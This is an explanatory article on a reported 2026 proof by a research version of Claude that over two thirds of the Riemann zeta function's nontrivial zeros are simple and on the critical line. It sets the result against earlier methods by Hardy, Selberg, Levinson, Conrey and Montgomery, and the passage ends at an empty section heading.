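# Claude's August 2026 result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function

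## What did Claude prove in August 2026?

On 10 August 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude, its large language model, had proved that at least 67.2% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. The best earlier figure was 41.6%. The zeta function is built from the whole numbers and closely tied to the primes. Its nontrivial zeros are the points that control how the primes are spread out, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all of them lie on the critical line. A member of Anthropic's staff had asked Claude to attempt this conjecture, known as the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic (2026) reported that the attempt failed but unexpectedly led to the theorem about proportions.

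Claude did much of the work through about 60 subagents, which are separate instances of Claude that the main instance starts and assigns tasks. It also produced a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The August theorem is separate from the Riemann Hypothesis, which was still open at the time. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that proof as correct.

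### The zeta function and its zeros

For a number s larger than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

At s = 2, for example, the total is about 1.645. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler found that multiplying together the factors 1/(1 − 1/p^s), one for each prime p, gives the same total. This works because every whole number splits into primes in exactly one way, and it is why we can learn about primes from a sum over all whole numbers. Riemann let s be a complex number, which is a point in a plane whose left-right position is its real part and whose height is its imaginary part.

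The terms of the sum shrink fast enough for the total to settle to a finite value only if the real part of s is greater than 1. At s = 1/2, for example, the terms are 1, 0.707, 0.577 and so on, and the total grows without limit. The zeros that matter all lie in the region where the series fails, so the function needs another definition there, which analytic continuation provides. Exactly one function agrees with the series wherever the series converges and is smooth, in the strict sense of complex analysis, on the whole plane except at s = 1. Mathematicians define zeta as that function.

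Flipping the sign of every second term gives the series 1 − 1/2^s + 1/3^s − …, which converges whenever the real part of s is above 0. Dividing its sum by 1 − 2^(1−s) gives the value of the zeta function in the region in question. The result agrees with the original series wherever that series converges. At s = 1/2, where the original series diverges, this method gives about −1.46.

A zero is a value of s at which ζ(s) = 0. The negative even numbers (−2, −4, −6, ...) are all zeros, and mathematicians call them trivial because they are easy to find and explain. Every other zero is nontrivial and lies in the critical strip, the region where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. The lowest nontrivial zero above the horizontal axis is near 1/2 + 14.13i, and the next is near 1/2 + 21.02i.

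These zeros are symmetric about the horizontal axis, so it is enough to count the ones above it. They are also symmetric about the critical line, the vertical line of points with real part 1/2. For example, a zero with real part 0.7 would have a partner at the same height with real part 0.3. Zeros off the line therefore come in pairs, called off-line pairs.

There are 78,498 primes up to 1,000,000, and the standard smooth approximation, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628. Riemann observed that the zeros of the zeta function govern this kind of error, as Claude (2026) recounts in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*. Each zero contributes a wave to the error. The higher the zero, the faster its wave oscillates. The zero's real part β sets how fast the wave grows, roughly like x^β when counting primes up to x.

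If every β equals 1/2, all the waves grow like the square root of x. They can't all grow more slowly than this, because a zero to the left of the line always has a partner to the right, whose wave grows faster. This is why Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the hypothesis as giving the "best possible control" over how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value.

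The Riemann hypothesis is the statement that every nontrivial zero has real part exactly 1/2. Riemann proposed it in an eight-page memoir on the number of primes below a given bound. He called it "sehr wahrscheinlich" (very likely) but did not pursue a proof, since he didn't need one for his immediate purpose. It has carried a $1 million prize since 2000.

### Counting infinitely many zeros

There are infinitely many nontrivial zeros, so "67.2% of them" needs a definition. The usual approach is to stop at some height T, count, and then let T grow. Write N(T) for the number of nontrivial zeros with imaginary part above 0 and at most T. To a good approximation, with natural logarithms,

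N(T) ≈ (T/2π) log(T/2πe).

For T = 100, T/2π is 15.92, dividing by e gives 5.855, and the logarithm of that is 1.767. Multiplying 15.92 by 1.767 gives 28.1. *Distinct zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (Wu, 2012) gives a fuller formula with an extra 7/8 and some small fluctuating terms. Adding the 7/8 gives 29.0, and the true count is 29. The zeros get closer together with height, and the formula gives about 1.75 million of them up to a height of 1,000,000.

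The proportion on the line is the share of these N(T) zeros that have real part 1/2, in the limit as T grows. That share might never settle on one value, so Pratt, Robles and colleagues (2018), in *More than five-twelfths of the zeros of ζ*, define the proportion as a lower limit, the largest level that the share eventually stays above, give or take an arbitrarily small margin.

Each zero also has a multiplicity, which is how many times it counts. The polynomial (x − 1)²(x − 3) has a zero at 1 that counts twice and a zero at 3 that counts once, so it has three zeros with multiplicity but two distinct zeros. A zero that counts once is called simple. These counts have to be kept separate for zeta because nobody has proved that all its zeros in the critical strip are simple, although nobody has found one that isn't. Knausgård (2026), in *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*,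 points out that there is no known way to deduce simplicity from the Riemann hypothesis.

Suppose a stretch of the strip contains six simple zeros on the line, one double zero on the line, and a pair of simple zeros off the line. Then N is 10, because the double zero counts twice. There are nine distinct zeros, eight zeros on the line (again counting the double zero twice), and six that are both simple and on the line. Claude's theorem gives minimum values for the number of simple zeros on the line divided by N, which is 6/10 here, and the number of distinct zeros divided by N, which is 9/10 here.

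### The theorem and its constants

The cleanest statement is in the version of the paper dated 21 August, which two Anthropic mathematicians signed after verifying Claude's argument. There Alpöge and Furman (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, consider the zeros with heights between T and 2T, counting them with multiplicity. As T tends to infinity:

- at least 2/3 − o(1) of them are simple and on the critical line;
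- the number of distinct zeros is at least 5/6 − o(1) of the total.

The o(1) stands for an error that shrinks to zero. For any margin, such as a tenth of a percentage point, there is a height beyond which the share of zeros that are simple and on the line never drops below two thirds minus that margin. The same holds for all the zeros from 0 up to T. In that case, the error shrinks at least as fast as a constant multiple of log log T / log T. This ratio shrinks slowly and is still about 0.12 at a height of a trillion.

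The theorem is unconditional, meaning that its proof does not assume the Riemann hypothesis or any other unproved statement. It also holds for primitive Dirichlet L-functions, close relatives of zeta that mathematicians use to study primes in arithmetic progressions.

The fractions 2/3 and 5/6 come from the simplest form of the proof. The argument probes the zeros with a family of test functions, all made from one fixed function, the window. A flat window gives 2/3 and 5/6. Swapping it for an arch of a cosine, cos(√2·s) for s between −1/2 and 1/2, raises the first constant to

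3/2 − (1/√2) cot(1/√2) = 0.6725007…

and the second to 0.83625…, which is halfway between the first constant and 1. The arch carries the names of Montgomery and Taylor, who reached the same 0.6725 for simple zeros in the 1970s by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. In September 2026 Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, arrived at both of Claude's constants by a different and simpler unconditional argument.

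| Share of zeros | Earlier record that Alpöge and Furman cite | Flat window | Cosine window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and on the critical line | 5/12 = 0.4166… | 2/3 = 0.6666… | 0.6725 |
| Distinct | 0.6603 | 5/6 = 0.8333… | 0.8362 |

Both earlier records need a correction. The 5/12 comes from Pratt and colleagues, whose bound of 0.417293 covers all zeros on the line, simple or not. Their bound for simple zeros on the line was 0.407511. The 0.6603 is Wu's figure for distinct zeros, but Lamzouri credits Ki and Lee with a proof that more than 70% are distinct. The improvement for simple zeros on the line was therefore slightly larger than the paper's comparison implies, and the improvement for distinct zeros was smaller.

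The headline figures are the same constants with the later digits cut off. Five twelfths is 41.666…%, which becomes 41.6%, and 67.25007…% becomes 67.2%. Rounding would have given 41.7% and 67.3%. Cutting the digits is safer for a minimum, because "at least 67.3%" would have been more than Claude proved. The headline also leaves out the word "simple", which makes it weaker than the theorem but still true, because the zeros on the line include the simple ones.

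### Why 67.2% is not two thirds of the hypothesis

The theorem gives a lower bound. As Alpöge and Furman stress, the argument doesn't cover the other third of the zeros, so it doesn't show that they lie somewhere else. The theorem is consistent with a true proportion of 67.25%, 80%, or 100%.

The numerical evidence in August strongly suggested that the proportion is 100%. Knausgård cites a computation covering every zero up to a height of 3 trillion, which is about 12 trillion zeros by the counting formula, and all of them are simple and on the line. But 12 trillion is still 0% of an infinite collection, so the computation doesn't determine the proportion in the limit, which depends entirely on the zeros higher up. Claude's theorem bounds that limiting proportion, but it doesn't identify any individual zero that is on the line.

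A single pair of zeros off the line would make the Riemann hypothesis false, no matter how many trillions of zeros lie on it, so the percentage doesn't mean that the hypothesis is two thirds proved. In the first version of the paper, Claude wrote that the results have "no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis in either direction". This is because the proof uses only facts about zeta that also hold for certain other functions, the Davenport–Heilbronn functions and some Epstein zeta functions. Those functions do have zeros off the line, so the proof can't rule out such zeros for zeta.

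James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, made a similar point about the whole family of methods. He told Howlett in *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* that, even on an optimistic view, "there is no pathway for any of these approaches" to reach the hypothesis itself.

Raising the figure to 100% would not have closed the gap either, and Howlett notes that it would not have earned the $1 million. In an infinite set, 100% can still leave infinitely many exceptions. For example, there are 1,000 perfect squares up to a million (0.1%) and a million up to a trillion (0.0001%). The share approaches zero, so in the limit 100% of whole numbers are not squares, even though there are infinitely many squares.

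Off-line zeros could thin out in the same way. If the number of them up to height T grew like the square root of T, while N(T) grows a little faster than T, the proportion of zeros on the line would be exactly 100%, with infinitely many exceptions. Those exceptions would matter a great deal for the primes, because each off-line pair has one zero to the right of the critical line, and the wave from that zero, however small at first, eventually outgrows the waves from all the zeros on the line.

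## How had mathematicians bounded the proportion before?

The records before Claude's came from two methods. The older one counts sign changes of a real function on the critical line. G. H. Hardy used it in 1914 to show that infinitely many zeros are on the line, and Atle Selberg used it in 1942 to show that a positive proportion are. In 1974 Norman Levinson introduced the other method, which limits how many zeros can be off the line. He used it to prove that at least one third of the zeros are on the line, and by 2020 later work had raised that to just over five twelfths.

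### Counting sign changes

At a point 1/2 + it on the critical line, the value of zeta is usually a complex number, which has no sign. Multiplying it by a suitable factor of absolute value 1 makes it real, and the result is Hardy's function Z(t). Z has the same zeros as zeta on the line. Because it is real and continuous, it must be zero somewhere between any two heights where it has opposite signs. For example, Z is −1.46 at t = 0. It stays negative until t = 14.13 and is then positive until t = 21.02, and these are the heights of the two lowest nontrivial zeros. Counting sign changes misses zeros of even multiplicity, where Z touches zero without crossing it.

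Hardy compared two integrals to show that Z changes sign even at heights too large to compute. If Z kept the same sign from T to 2T, the integral of Z over that interval would have the same size as the integral of |Z|. According to Siu's *Theorem of Selberg on Positive Percentage of Zeroes of Riemann Zeta Function* (2005), the integral of Z is at most a constant times T^(7/8), while the integral of |Z| is at least a constant times T. The first is therefore smaller for every large enough T, so Z changes sign between T and 2T, and there are infinitely many zeros on the line.

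This guarantees only one zero each time the height doubles. In 1921 Hardy and J. E. Littlewood made the comparison on about T short intervals instead, and proved that the number of zeros on the line up to height T is at least a constant times T. Carl Ludwig Siegel used a different argument in 1932 to show that the constant can be about 0.0266. But the total number of zeros grows like T log T, so the share guaranteed by Siegel's bound falls from about 1.5% at a height of a million to about 0.7% at a trillion, and tends to 0% as the height increases.

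The comparison loses so much because it relies on the average of Z², which a few very large values dominate. If 99 numbers equal 1 and one equals 100, the average of their squares is about 101, and nearly all of that comes from the 100. Selberg damped the large values with an auxiliary function called a mollifier. He took a finite sum M that approximates 1/√ζ and multiplied Z by |M|². Since |M|² is never negative, it can't create a false sign change.

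Damping the large values let Selberg use intervals about as short as the average gap between zeros. Siu explains that a fixed fraction of these intervals must contain a sign change. There are about T log T intervals, so the number of zeros on the line grows at the same rate as the total number of zeros.

Selberg's proportion was positive but tiny, and he didn't calculate it. S.-H. Min did so in a 1947 Oxford dissertation and got about one in 14 million. Pearce-Crump (2026), in *Optimising Selberg's method for critical zeros*, has since raised the figure to 6.78%, the best obtained by this method. He started from a little-known Russian paper from 1974, in which Zhuravlev gave a proportion of 2/21, or about 9.5%. Pearce-Crump found that the argument was missing a factor of 2 and that the correct figure was 2.48%. Most of the improvement from 2.48% to 6.78% came from calculating the exact value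 of a sum that Zhuravlev had only bounded. Pearce-Crump credits Claude with the optimisation that produced the final constant.

This version of the method can't be improved much. Selberg's coefficients, those of 1/√ζ, are already the best of their kind. Pearce-Crump also tried many ways of tapering them towards the end of the sum, and the best changed the result only in the eighth decimal place. Adding several squared mollifiers doesn't help either.

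The remaining limit is the mollifier's length, the number of terms in the sum, which has to stay below T^(1/4). The percentage is proportional to the exponent, so the same formula would give only about 13.6% even if it held up to T^(1/2). Pearce-Crump says the work's value lies in its use for relatives of the zeta function, where other methods may not be available.

Another, even weaker way to detect sign changes, due to F. V. Atkinson in 1948, compares Z at two nearby points. Baluyot, in *On the zeros of Riemann's zeta-function on the critical line*, added a mollifier to it and obtained a bound of about 0.01%. Even with mollifiers of any length, his version would give less than 0.9%.

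### Levinson's method

Levinson instead bounded the number of zeros off the line. These come in pairs symmetric about the line, so if at most a third of all zeros lie to its left, at most a third lie to its right, and at least a third must lie on it.

The obvious approach would be to count zeta's zeros on one side directly. However, the available tool can't separate zeros just to the right of the line from the many zeros on it. Levinson therefore switched to an auxiliary function,

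G(s) = ζ(s) + ζ′(s)/L, where L = log(T/2π)

and ζ′ is the derivative of zeta. Conrey, Farmer and colleagues (2025), in *Short mollifiers of the Riemann zeta-function*, explain why it works. Levinson and Hugh Montgomery had proved that zeta and its derivative have essentially the same number of zeros to the left of the line. By the symmetry of zeta, the zeros of ζ′ on the left correspond to zeros of G on the right. Zeta's simple zeros on the line are no longer in the way, because G isn't zero at those points. So the task is to show that G has few zeros to the right of the line.

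The tool for this is Littlewood's lemma, which relates the zeros of a function inside a rectangle to the function's size along the left edge. Levinson put that edge slightly to the left of the critical line, at real part a = 1/2 − R/L, where R is a constant that he could choose. Apart from negligible terms, the lemma gives

2π × (sum of the zeros' distances from the left edge) = ∫ log|G(a + it)| dt,

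with the integral running from 0 to T. Every zero to the right of the critical line is at least R/L from the edge, so a small integral means that there can't be many of them.

The integral of a logarithm is hard to evaluate, but the average of log|G| is at most half the logarithm of the average of |G|², as Gonek, in *Three Lectures on the Riemann Zeta-Function*, shows. The average of |G|² is called the mean square. On its own it grows with T, which would make the bound useless. This is where the mollifier comes in. Levinson multiplied G by a finite sum M that approximates 1/ζ:

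M(s) = Σ μ(n) n^(a − 1/2 − s) · log(y/n)/log y, summed over n up to y = T^θ.

Here μ(n) is 0 if the square of a prime divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The last factor tapers the sum smoothly to zero at n = y, and the exponent θ measures the mollifier's length. M may also have zeros, but these only add to the count, so the upper bound still holds.

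The mean square of GM approaches a constant c as T grows. Littlewood's lemma then shows that G has at most (L/R) × (T/2π) × (log c)/2 zeros to the right of the line. There are about TL/2π zeros of zeta in total, so this is a share of log c/(2R). Doubling it to cover both sides gives

proportion on the line ≥ 1 − (log c)/R.

If c were 1, the proportion would be 100%. Evaluating c is the hard part. It took Levinson over 30 pages, according to *A short proof of Levinson's theorem* (Young, 2010), which proves the whole theorem in eight pages. Pratt and colleagues found a point where 24 cancellations happen at once.

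With R = 1.3, the formula that Conrey and colleagues give for c works out at

c ≈ 0.5 + 0.738/θ + 0.749θ.

Levinson could take θ up to 1/2, which makes c about 2.35. The logarithm of c is then 0.854. Dividing this by 1.3 gives 0.657, and subtracting that from 1 shows that the proportion is at least 34.3%. Baluyot gives Levinson's constant as 0.3474, which is slightly higher.

The zeros the method counts are also simple. At a double zero of zeta, ζ and ζ′ are both zero, so G is zero there too, which lowers the proportion the method can prove. Roger Heath-Brown pointed this out in 1979, as Montgomery and Vaughan note in their textbook chapter *Zeros* (2010).

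Pratt and colleagues describe Selberg's method as safe and Levinson's as a gamble. Selberg's method counts sign changes, so it can never give a negative number, whereas Levinson's formula can. With θ = 1/10 and the other choices unchanged, Levinson's formula gives a lower bound of about −60%, which is useless. Conrey and colleagues showed in 2025 that, with a better choice of G, a mollifier of any length gives a positive proportion. Until then, many mathematicians had believed that Levinson's method needed a long mollifier, because short ones could give negative bounds.

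### Why the gains became small

Lengthening the mollifier by raising θ from 1/2 to 4/7 in the formula above, with nothing else changed, increases the proportion from 34.3% to 38.7%. But a longer mollifier also makes the mean square much harder to evaluate.

Squaring a sum produces a term for every pair of indices m and n. The terms with m = n add up, while the others oscillate with t. Gonek shows that the oscillating terms largely cancel if the sum has fewer than about T terms, but in longer sums they can be as large as the main contribution. At height T, zeta behaves like a sum of roughly T^(1/2) terms, so multiplying it by a mollifier of T^θ terms gives a sum of length about T^(1/2 + θ). θ = 1/2 was the natural barrier because the length reaches about T there.

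To get past it, mathematicians had to prove that the oscillating terms still cancel. Balasubramanian, Conrey and Heath-Brown reached 9/17 in 1985, using bounds for Kloosterman sums, which are finite sums of complex numbers of absolute value 1. In *At least two fifths of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (1989), Conrey used deeper results on these sums to reach 4/7. He also put higher derivatives of zeta into G and used a more flexible taper in the mollifier. Together these changes gave a lower bound of 40.88%.

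Nobody has pushed this main mollifier beyond 4/7 since. Later authors added a second piece to it instead:

| Year | Mathematicians | Length θ of each piece | Proportion on the line, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Levinson | 1/2 | 34.74% |
| 1983 | Conrey | 1/2 | 36.58% |
| 1989 | Conrey | 4/7 | 40.88% |
| 2011 | Bui, Conrey and Young | 4/7 and 1/2 | 41.05% |
| 2012 | Feng | 4/7 and 3/7 | 41.07% |
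| 2020 | Pratt and colleagues | 4/7 and 4/7 | 41.72% |

Feng had claimed a larger proportion than the table shows. An early version of Feng's paper assumed a length of 4/7 for the second piece and gave 41.7288%. Feng later reduced the length to 1/2, which gave 41.28%, but other mathematicians found a gap in the argument, which was secure only for a length of 3/7. In the meantime, *On a choice of the mollified function in the Levinson-Conrey method* (Preobrazhenskiĭ and Preobrazhenskaya, 2014) improved 41.28% to 41.2948%, still assuming Feng's lengths.

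Pratt and Robles closed the gap in 2018 by proving that the second piece could be as long as 6/11. Later that year, Pratt and colleagues posted a paper extending it to 4/7. Their constant of 41.7293% is almost the same as Feng's early figure, so their main achievement was to prove that the length he had assumed was allowed. Wu had posted an independent proof by a different method shortly before, and Pratt and colleagues confirm that the two bounds agree.

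More elaborate mollifiers soon become unmanageable. Pratt and colleagues developed a general version that takes account of derivatives of zeta up to any order, but their record uses only the first derivative. They illustrate the general version's complexity with diagrams, one for each way of grouping the factors. A small example needs 15 diagrams with two derivatives and 282 with three.

The method is also inherently wasteful, as Feng describes in *Zeros of the Riemann zeta function on the critical line* (2010). Replacing zeta with G pushes the zeros on the critical line to the left, but a positive proportion of them don't move far. Some stay inside the rectangle and add to the sum in Littlewood's lemma, even though they aren't evidence of zeros off the line. Moving the left edge closer to the critical line would exclude more of them, but that would make R smaller, and the formula divides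 by R.

In principle, longer mollifiers could overcome these limits. David Farmer showed that if θ could be arbitrarily large, the proportion would be 100%, and Bettin and Gonek later proved that the Riemann hypothesis would follow. But mathematicians had only reached θ = 4/7, and even θ = 1 would give only about 47% with Levinson's original choices.

### Did 37 years add only 0.8 percentage points?

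The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *Anthropic内部神秘模型在黎曼猜想上取得突破* that Claude had raised the bound by 25.6 percentage points, whereas mathematicians had raised it by 0.8 in the previous 37 years.

The published constants support this. Conrey proved 40.88% in 1989, 37 years before the announcement, which is 0.85 points below 41.7293% and 0.79 below five twelfths. The difference between the fractions in the papers' titles, two fifths and five twelfths, is larger, at 1.67 points, but Conrey had already proved more than two fifths. The 25.6 figure is also right if measured from five twelfths, and becomes 25.5 if measured from the exact constant of Pratt and colleagues.

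From 1989 to 2018 the record rose by 0.85 percentage points, and it then didn't change for eight years. It had risen much faster before 1989, by about 6 points in the 15 years after Levinson's first result. Claude's proof built on Montgomery's separate study of the gaps between zeros instead of continuing this line of work, and it used no mollifier.

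## Why did Montgomery's argument need the Riemann hypothesis?

In 1973 Hugh Montgomery proved, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple. According to Goldston and Suriajaya's *Zeta Zeros on the Critical Line* (2025), nobody had previously shown even that infinitely many are simple, with or without the hypothesis. Montgomery summed a quantity over all pairs of zeros, calculated the total from the primes, and then discarded every pair except those in which the two zeros coincide. The hypothesis guaranteed that none of the discarded terms was negative.

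### Zeros on one side, primes on the other

An explicit formula is an identity with a sum over zeta zeros on one side and a sum over prime powers, plus some known terms, on the other. Durkan, Hughes and Pearce-Crump (2026), in *Generalisations of the Landau–Gonek Theorem and applications to mean values of zeta*, use the name for a formula that Edmund Landau proved in 1911. Choose a number x greater than 1, raise it to the power ρ for each zero ρ = β + iγ with height γ between 0 and T, and add up the results:

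Σ x^ρ = −(T/2π) Λ(x) + a small error.

Λ(x) is log p if x is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. For a fixed x, the error is at most a constant multiple of log T. At T = 1,000,000, the main term is about −110,000 for x = 2 and x = 8, both powers of 2. It is about −310,000 for x = 7 and zero for x = 6. Aryan (2019), in *On an extension of the Landau-Gonek formula*, notes that a long enough sum over zeros can therefore test whether a number is prime.

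Montgomery used a version that concentrates on the zeros near a chosen height t. Under the Riemann hypothesis it is

Σ 2x^(i(γ − t)) / (1 + (t − γ)²) = −Σ Λ(n) n^(−1/2 − it) min(n/x, x/n) + known terms.

The left side is the zero side, where a zero counts for less the further it is from height t. The right side is the prime side, where a prime power n counts for less the further it is from x. Because t and x can be chosen freely, the formula is a large family of identities.

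### Montgomery's sum over pairs

Montgomery took the squared absolute value of each side and integrated over t from 0 to T. This turned the zero side into a sum over pairs of zeros. He wrote x as T^α and divided by N, the number of zeros up to height T. Apart from negligible terms, this gives

F(α) = (1/N) Σ T^(iα(γ − γ′)) w(γ − γ′), where w(u) = 4/(4 + u²).

The sum covers all ordered pairs of zeros up to height T, including each zero paired with itself. It depends only on the differences between the zeros' heights, and mathematicians call the statistics of these differences pair correlation. The factor w reduces the influence of pairs whose zeros are far apart.

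The prime side has a term for every pair of prime powers m and n. As in the mean squares of Levinson's method, the terms with m = n add up. The others rotate in the complex plane as t increases, at a speed set by log(n/m), and largely cancel out if they complete many turns. For T = 1,000,000, the term for the primes 1,009 and 1,013 makes about 630 turns. Keeping only the terms with m = n, Montgomery found that

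F(α) = T^(−2α) log T + α + a small error, for α between 0 and 1.

The first part comes from the known terms in the explicit formula and is a tall, narrow spike at α = 0. The second part, α, comes from the primes. F is the same at −α as at α, so the formula for F also covers the range from −1 to 0.

The calculation stops at α = 1, where x reaches T. Beyond that, neighbouring prime powers can be so close in proportion to their size that their terms hardly rotate. For example, 1,000,000,007 and 1,000,000,009 are both prime, and with T still at 1,000,000, their term makes only about 0.03% of a turn, so it doesn't cancel. The total then depends on how often prime powers occur close together. Claude noted in the 11 August version of its paper that evaluating it would require information about prime pairs as strong as the Hardy–Littlewood conjectures. Because of this limit, which mathematicians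 call Fourier support 1, the theorem can evaluate a sum over pairs of zeros only if that sum can be built from the values of F between −1 and 1.

Montgomery also made a conjecture about F beyond 1. Together with his theorem, this gave him a complete picture of the function and led him to the pair correlation conjecture, as *From Quantum Systems to L-Functions* (2015) recounts. The conjecture predicts how many pairs of zeros have heights that differ by at most λ times the average gap:

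N × ∫ (1 − (sin πu / πu)²) du, integrated from 0 to λ.

For λ = 1/2, the integral is about 0.11, so every 100 zeros should give about 11 pairs within half an average gap of each other, compared with 50 if the heights were scattered at random. Zeros seem to repel each other, and the eigenvalues of large random Hermitian matrices follow the same formula.

### From four thirds to two thirds

To count simple zeros, Montgomery needed only the part of F that he had evaluated. He multiplied F(α) by 1 − |α| and integrated from −1 to 1. The spike contributes 1 to this integral and the α part contributes 1/3, for a total of 4/3. On the zero side, the same operation gives

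Σ (sin v / v)² w(γ − γ′) = (4/3 + o(1)) N, where v = ½(γ − γ′) log T.

The function (sin v / v)² is called the Fejér kernel. It equals 1 when the two heights are the same, and it is never negative for real v. Since w is always positive, no term in the sum is negative. Montgomery could therefore discard every pair with different heights without increasing the total.

The remaining pairs have γ = γ′. If every zero is on the critical line, two zeros at the same height must be the same point. A zero of multiplicity m appears m times in the list of zeros, so it forms m² ordered pairs with itself. Hence, adding over distinct zeros,

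Σ m² ≤ (4/3 + o(1)) N.

The multiplicities add up to N, so the sum of their squares can't be this small unless many of them are 1. The square m² equals 2m − 1 when m = 1 and is at least 2m for every larger whole number m, so the sum of the squares is at least 2N minus the number of simple zeros. The number of simple zeros is therefore at least 2N − (4/3)N, which is two thirds of N, up to the shrinking error.

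This bound can't guarantee that more than two thirds of the zeros are simple. For example, eight simple zeros and two double zeros make twelve, counted with multiplicity. The sum of the squares is 8 + 4 + 4 = 16, which is exactly four thirds of 12, and two thirds of the zeros are simple. There are ten distinct zeros, or five sixths of the total. Conrey, Ghosh and Gonek used the inequality m² ≥ 3m − 2 to show that, under the hypothesis, the number of distinct zeros is always at least five sixths of the total.

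The two-thirds figure also depends on using F all the way to 1. If the calculation stopped at a smaller value λ, the guaranteed proportion would be 2 − 1/λ − λ/3. This is 48.3% at λ = 0.8, and it falls to zero at about λ = 0.55.

Montgomery and Taylor soon raised the proportion to 0.6725 by replacing 1 − |α| with a better weighting. In 2020 Chirre, Gonçalves and de Laat raised it to 0.6792. They used the values of F up to 1 and the fact that F is never negative beyond 1. They found their weighting by semidefinite programming, a computer optimisation method.

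The highest figure, 19/27 or about 0.7037, came from a different approach that uses a mollifier and averages the derivative of zeta over its zeros. The derivative is nonzero at a zero exactly when that zero is simple. Conrey, Ghosh and Gonek first obtained 19/27 in 1998, assuming both the Riemann hypothesis and the generalised Lindelöf hypothesis, which is also unproved. Bui and Heath-Brown removed the need for the Lindelöf assumption in 2013.

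### What goes wrong off the line

Montgomery's argument needed the Riemann hypothesis on the zero side; his calculation on the prime side didn't use it. If two zeros have different real parts, their difference ρ − ρ′ is not just i times the difference in their heights. The explicit formula depends on the whole difference, so the v in the Fejér kernel becomes complex, and the kernel can then take complex values, including ones with a negative real part.

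Suppose T is a trillion, so that log T is about 27.6. If two zeros on the line are one average gap apart, v is π and their term is zero. Moving one of them sideways to real part 0.6 gives the term a real part of about −0.20. The term also gains an imaginary part, which cancels with the imaginary part of the term from the moved zero's partner at real part 0.4.

Terms can also become very large. A zero with real part 0.7 and its partner at 0.3 have the same height, and their term is more than 500, although it would be 1 if only the heights mattered. The negative terms are the problem, since large positive terms alone would only use up more of the total. If two numbers add up to 4, neither can be more than 4 unless the other is negative, but if one is −6, the other is 10. In the same way, the pairs at equal heights could add up to more than (4/3)N, with negative terms elsewhere cancelling the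 excess.

Without the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians knew the total of one sum from the explicit formula, but its terms could have either sign. Another sum, which used only the heights of the zeros, had non-negative terms, but the formula didn't give its total. The hypothesis makes the two sums identical, so the known total applies to the sum with non-negative terms.

Lamzouri explains why no kernel can work without some information about the zeros' real parts. Without that information, the kernel's real part would have to be non-negative at every complex number. The available kernels are entire functions, meaning that they are complex-differentiable everywhere, and an entire function whose real part is never negative must be constant. A constant kernel would be useless because it would give distant pairs of zeros the same weight as coinciding ones.

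### Weakening the assumption

The first step was to calculate the total without the hypothesis. Aryan did this for the Fejér kernel in a paper posted in 2019 and published in 2022. He showed that, for any α below 1, the sum over all complex zeros, with a smooth cutoff in height, is (1/α + α/3) times the number of zeros. The factor approaches 4/3 as α approaches 1.

To deduce that two thirds of the zeros are simple, he still needed to assume that zeros far from the critical line are rare. His assumption is that the number of zeros up to height T with real part above σ is at most a constant multiple of T^(2(1 − σ)), divided by a power of log T greater than the fourth. At σ = 0.75, this allows somewhat fewer than √T zeros. The assumption is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, which allows no zeros off the line.

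In *An unconditional Montgomery Theorem for Pair Correlation of Zeros*, Baluyot, Goldston and colleagues (2023) went further and evaluated F itself for every α from 0 to 1. They replaced the differences between heights in Montgomery's definition with the full complex differences ρ − ρ′, and the rest of the proof was nearly identical to his. Ramūnas Garunkštis and Julija Paliulionytė later found a mistake in the theorem's error terms. The team corrected it without changing any of the theorem's applications.

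With F available, the team could choose a kernel that still works when zeros lie slightly off the critical line. They used one due to Kai-Man Tsang, whose real part stays positive in a narrow strip. If all the zeros with heights between T^(3/8) and T are within 1/(2 log T) of the critical line, at least 61.7% of the zeros are simple. When T is a trillion, the condition allows real parts between about 0.482 and 0.518. Allowing for zeros off the line weakens the bound, since the Riemann hypothesis gives 67.25% with Montgomery and Taylor's kernel.

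*Pair Correlation of Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function I* (Baluyot, Goldston and colleagues, 2025) showed that the method does provide information about whether the zeros are on the line, correcting the same team's 2023 statement that it "neither requires nor provides any information" about this. The team had treated off-line zeros only as an obstacle to counting simple ones, but the pairs at equal heights also show how many zeros are off the line.

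The two zeros of an off-line pair are at the same height, so pairing each with itself and with the other gives four ordered pairs, as many as a double zero on the line gives. Montgomery's sum therefore penalises both in the same way. The mathematician Kannan Soundararajan suggested a simple way to express this using the horizontal multiplicity H, which is the number of zeros at a given height, counted with multiplicity. If H is 1, the only zero at that height must be simple and on the line, since an off-line zero would have a partner there.

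Suppose the number of ordered pairs at equal heights is at most C × N. This number equals the sum of H over all the zeros, so the sum of 2 − H is at least (2 − C)N. Only zeros with H = 1 contribute a positive amount to that sum, and each contributes 1, so at least (2 − C)N zeros are simple and on the line.

The earlier example had ten zeros, with six simple zeros on the line, one double zero on the line and one off-line pair. If they are all at different heights apart from the off-line pair, they form 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 pairs at equal heights. Then 2 × 10 − 14 = 6, which is the number of simple zeros on the line.

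With Montgomery's value of C = 4/3, the guaranteed proportion is two thirds. Soundararajan also pointed out that at least eight ninths of the zeros would then be simple, on the line, or both. This counting step needs no assumption about where the zeros are, but obtaining C = 4/3 does.

Goldston and Suriajaya write that for 50 years it seems nobody, including Goldston, had thought seriously about Montgomery's proof without the hypothesis. Their group spent almost two years weakening the assumption before seeing the connection with zeros on the line. In their view, one had to "take seriously the possibility that RH is false", not just stop assuming the hypothesis, to see the extra pairs at equal heights.

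### How close to the line?

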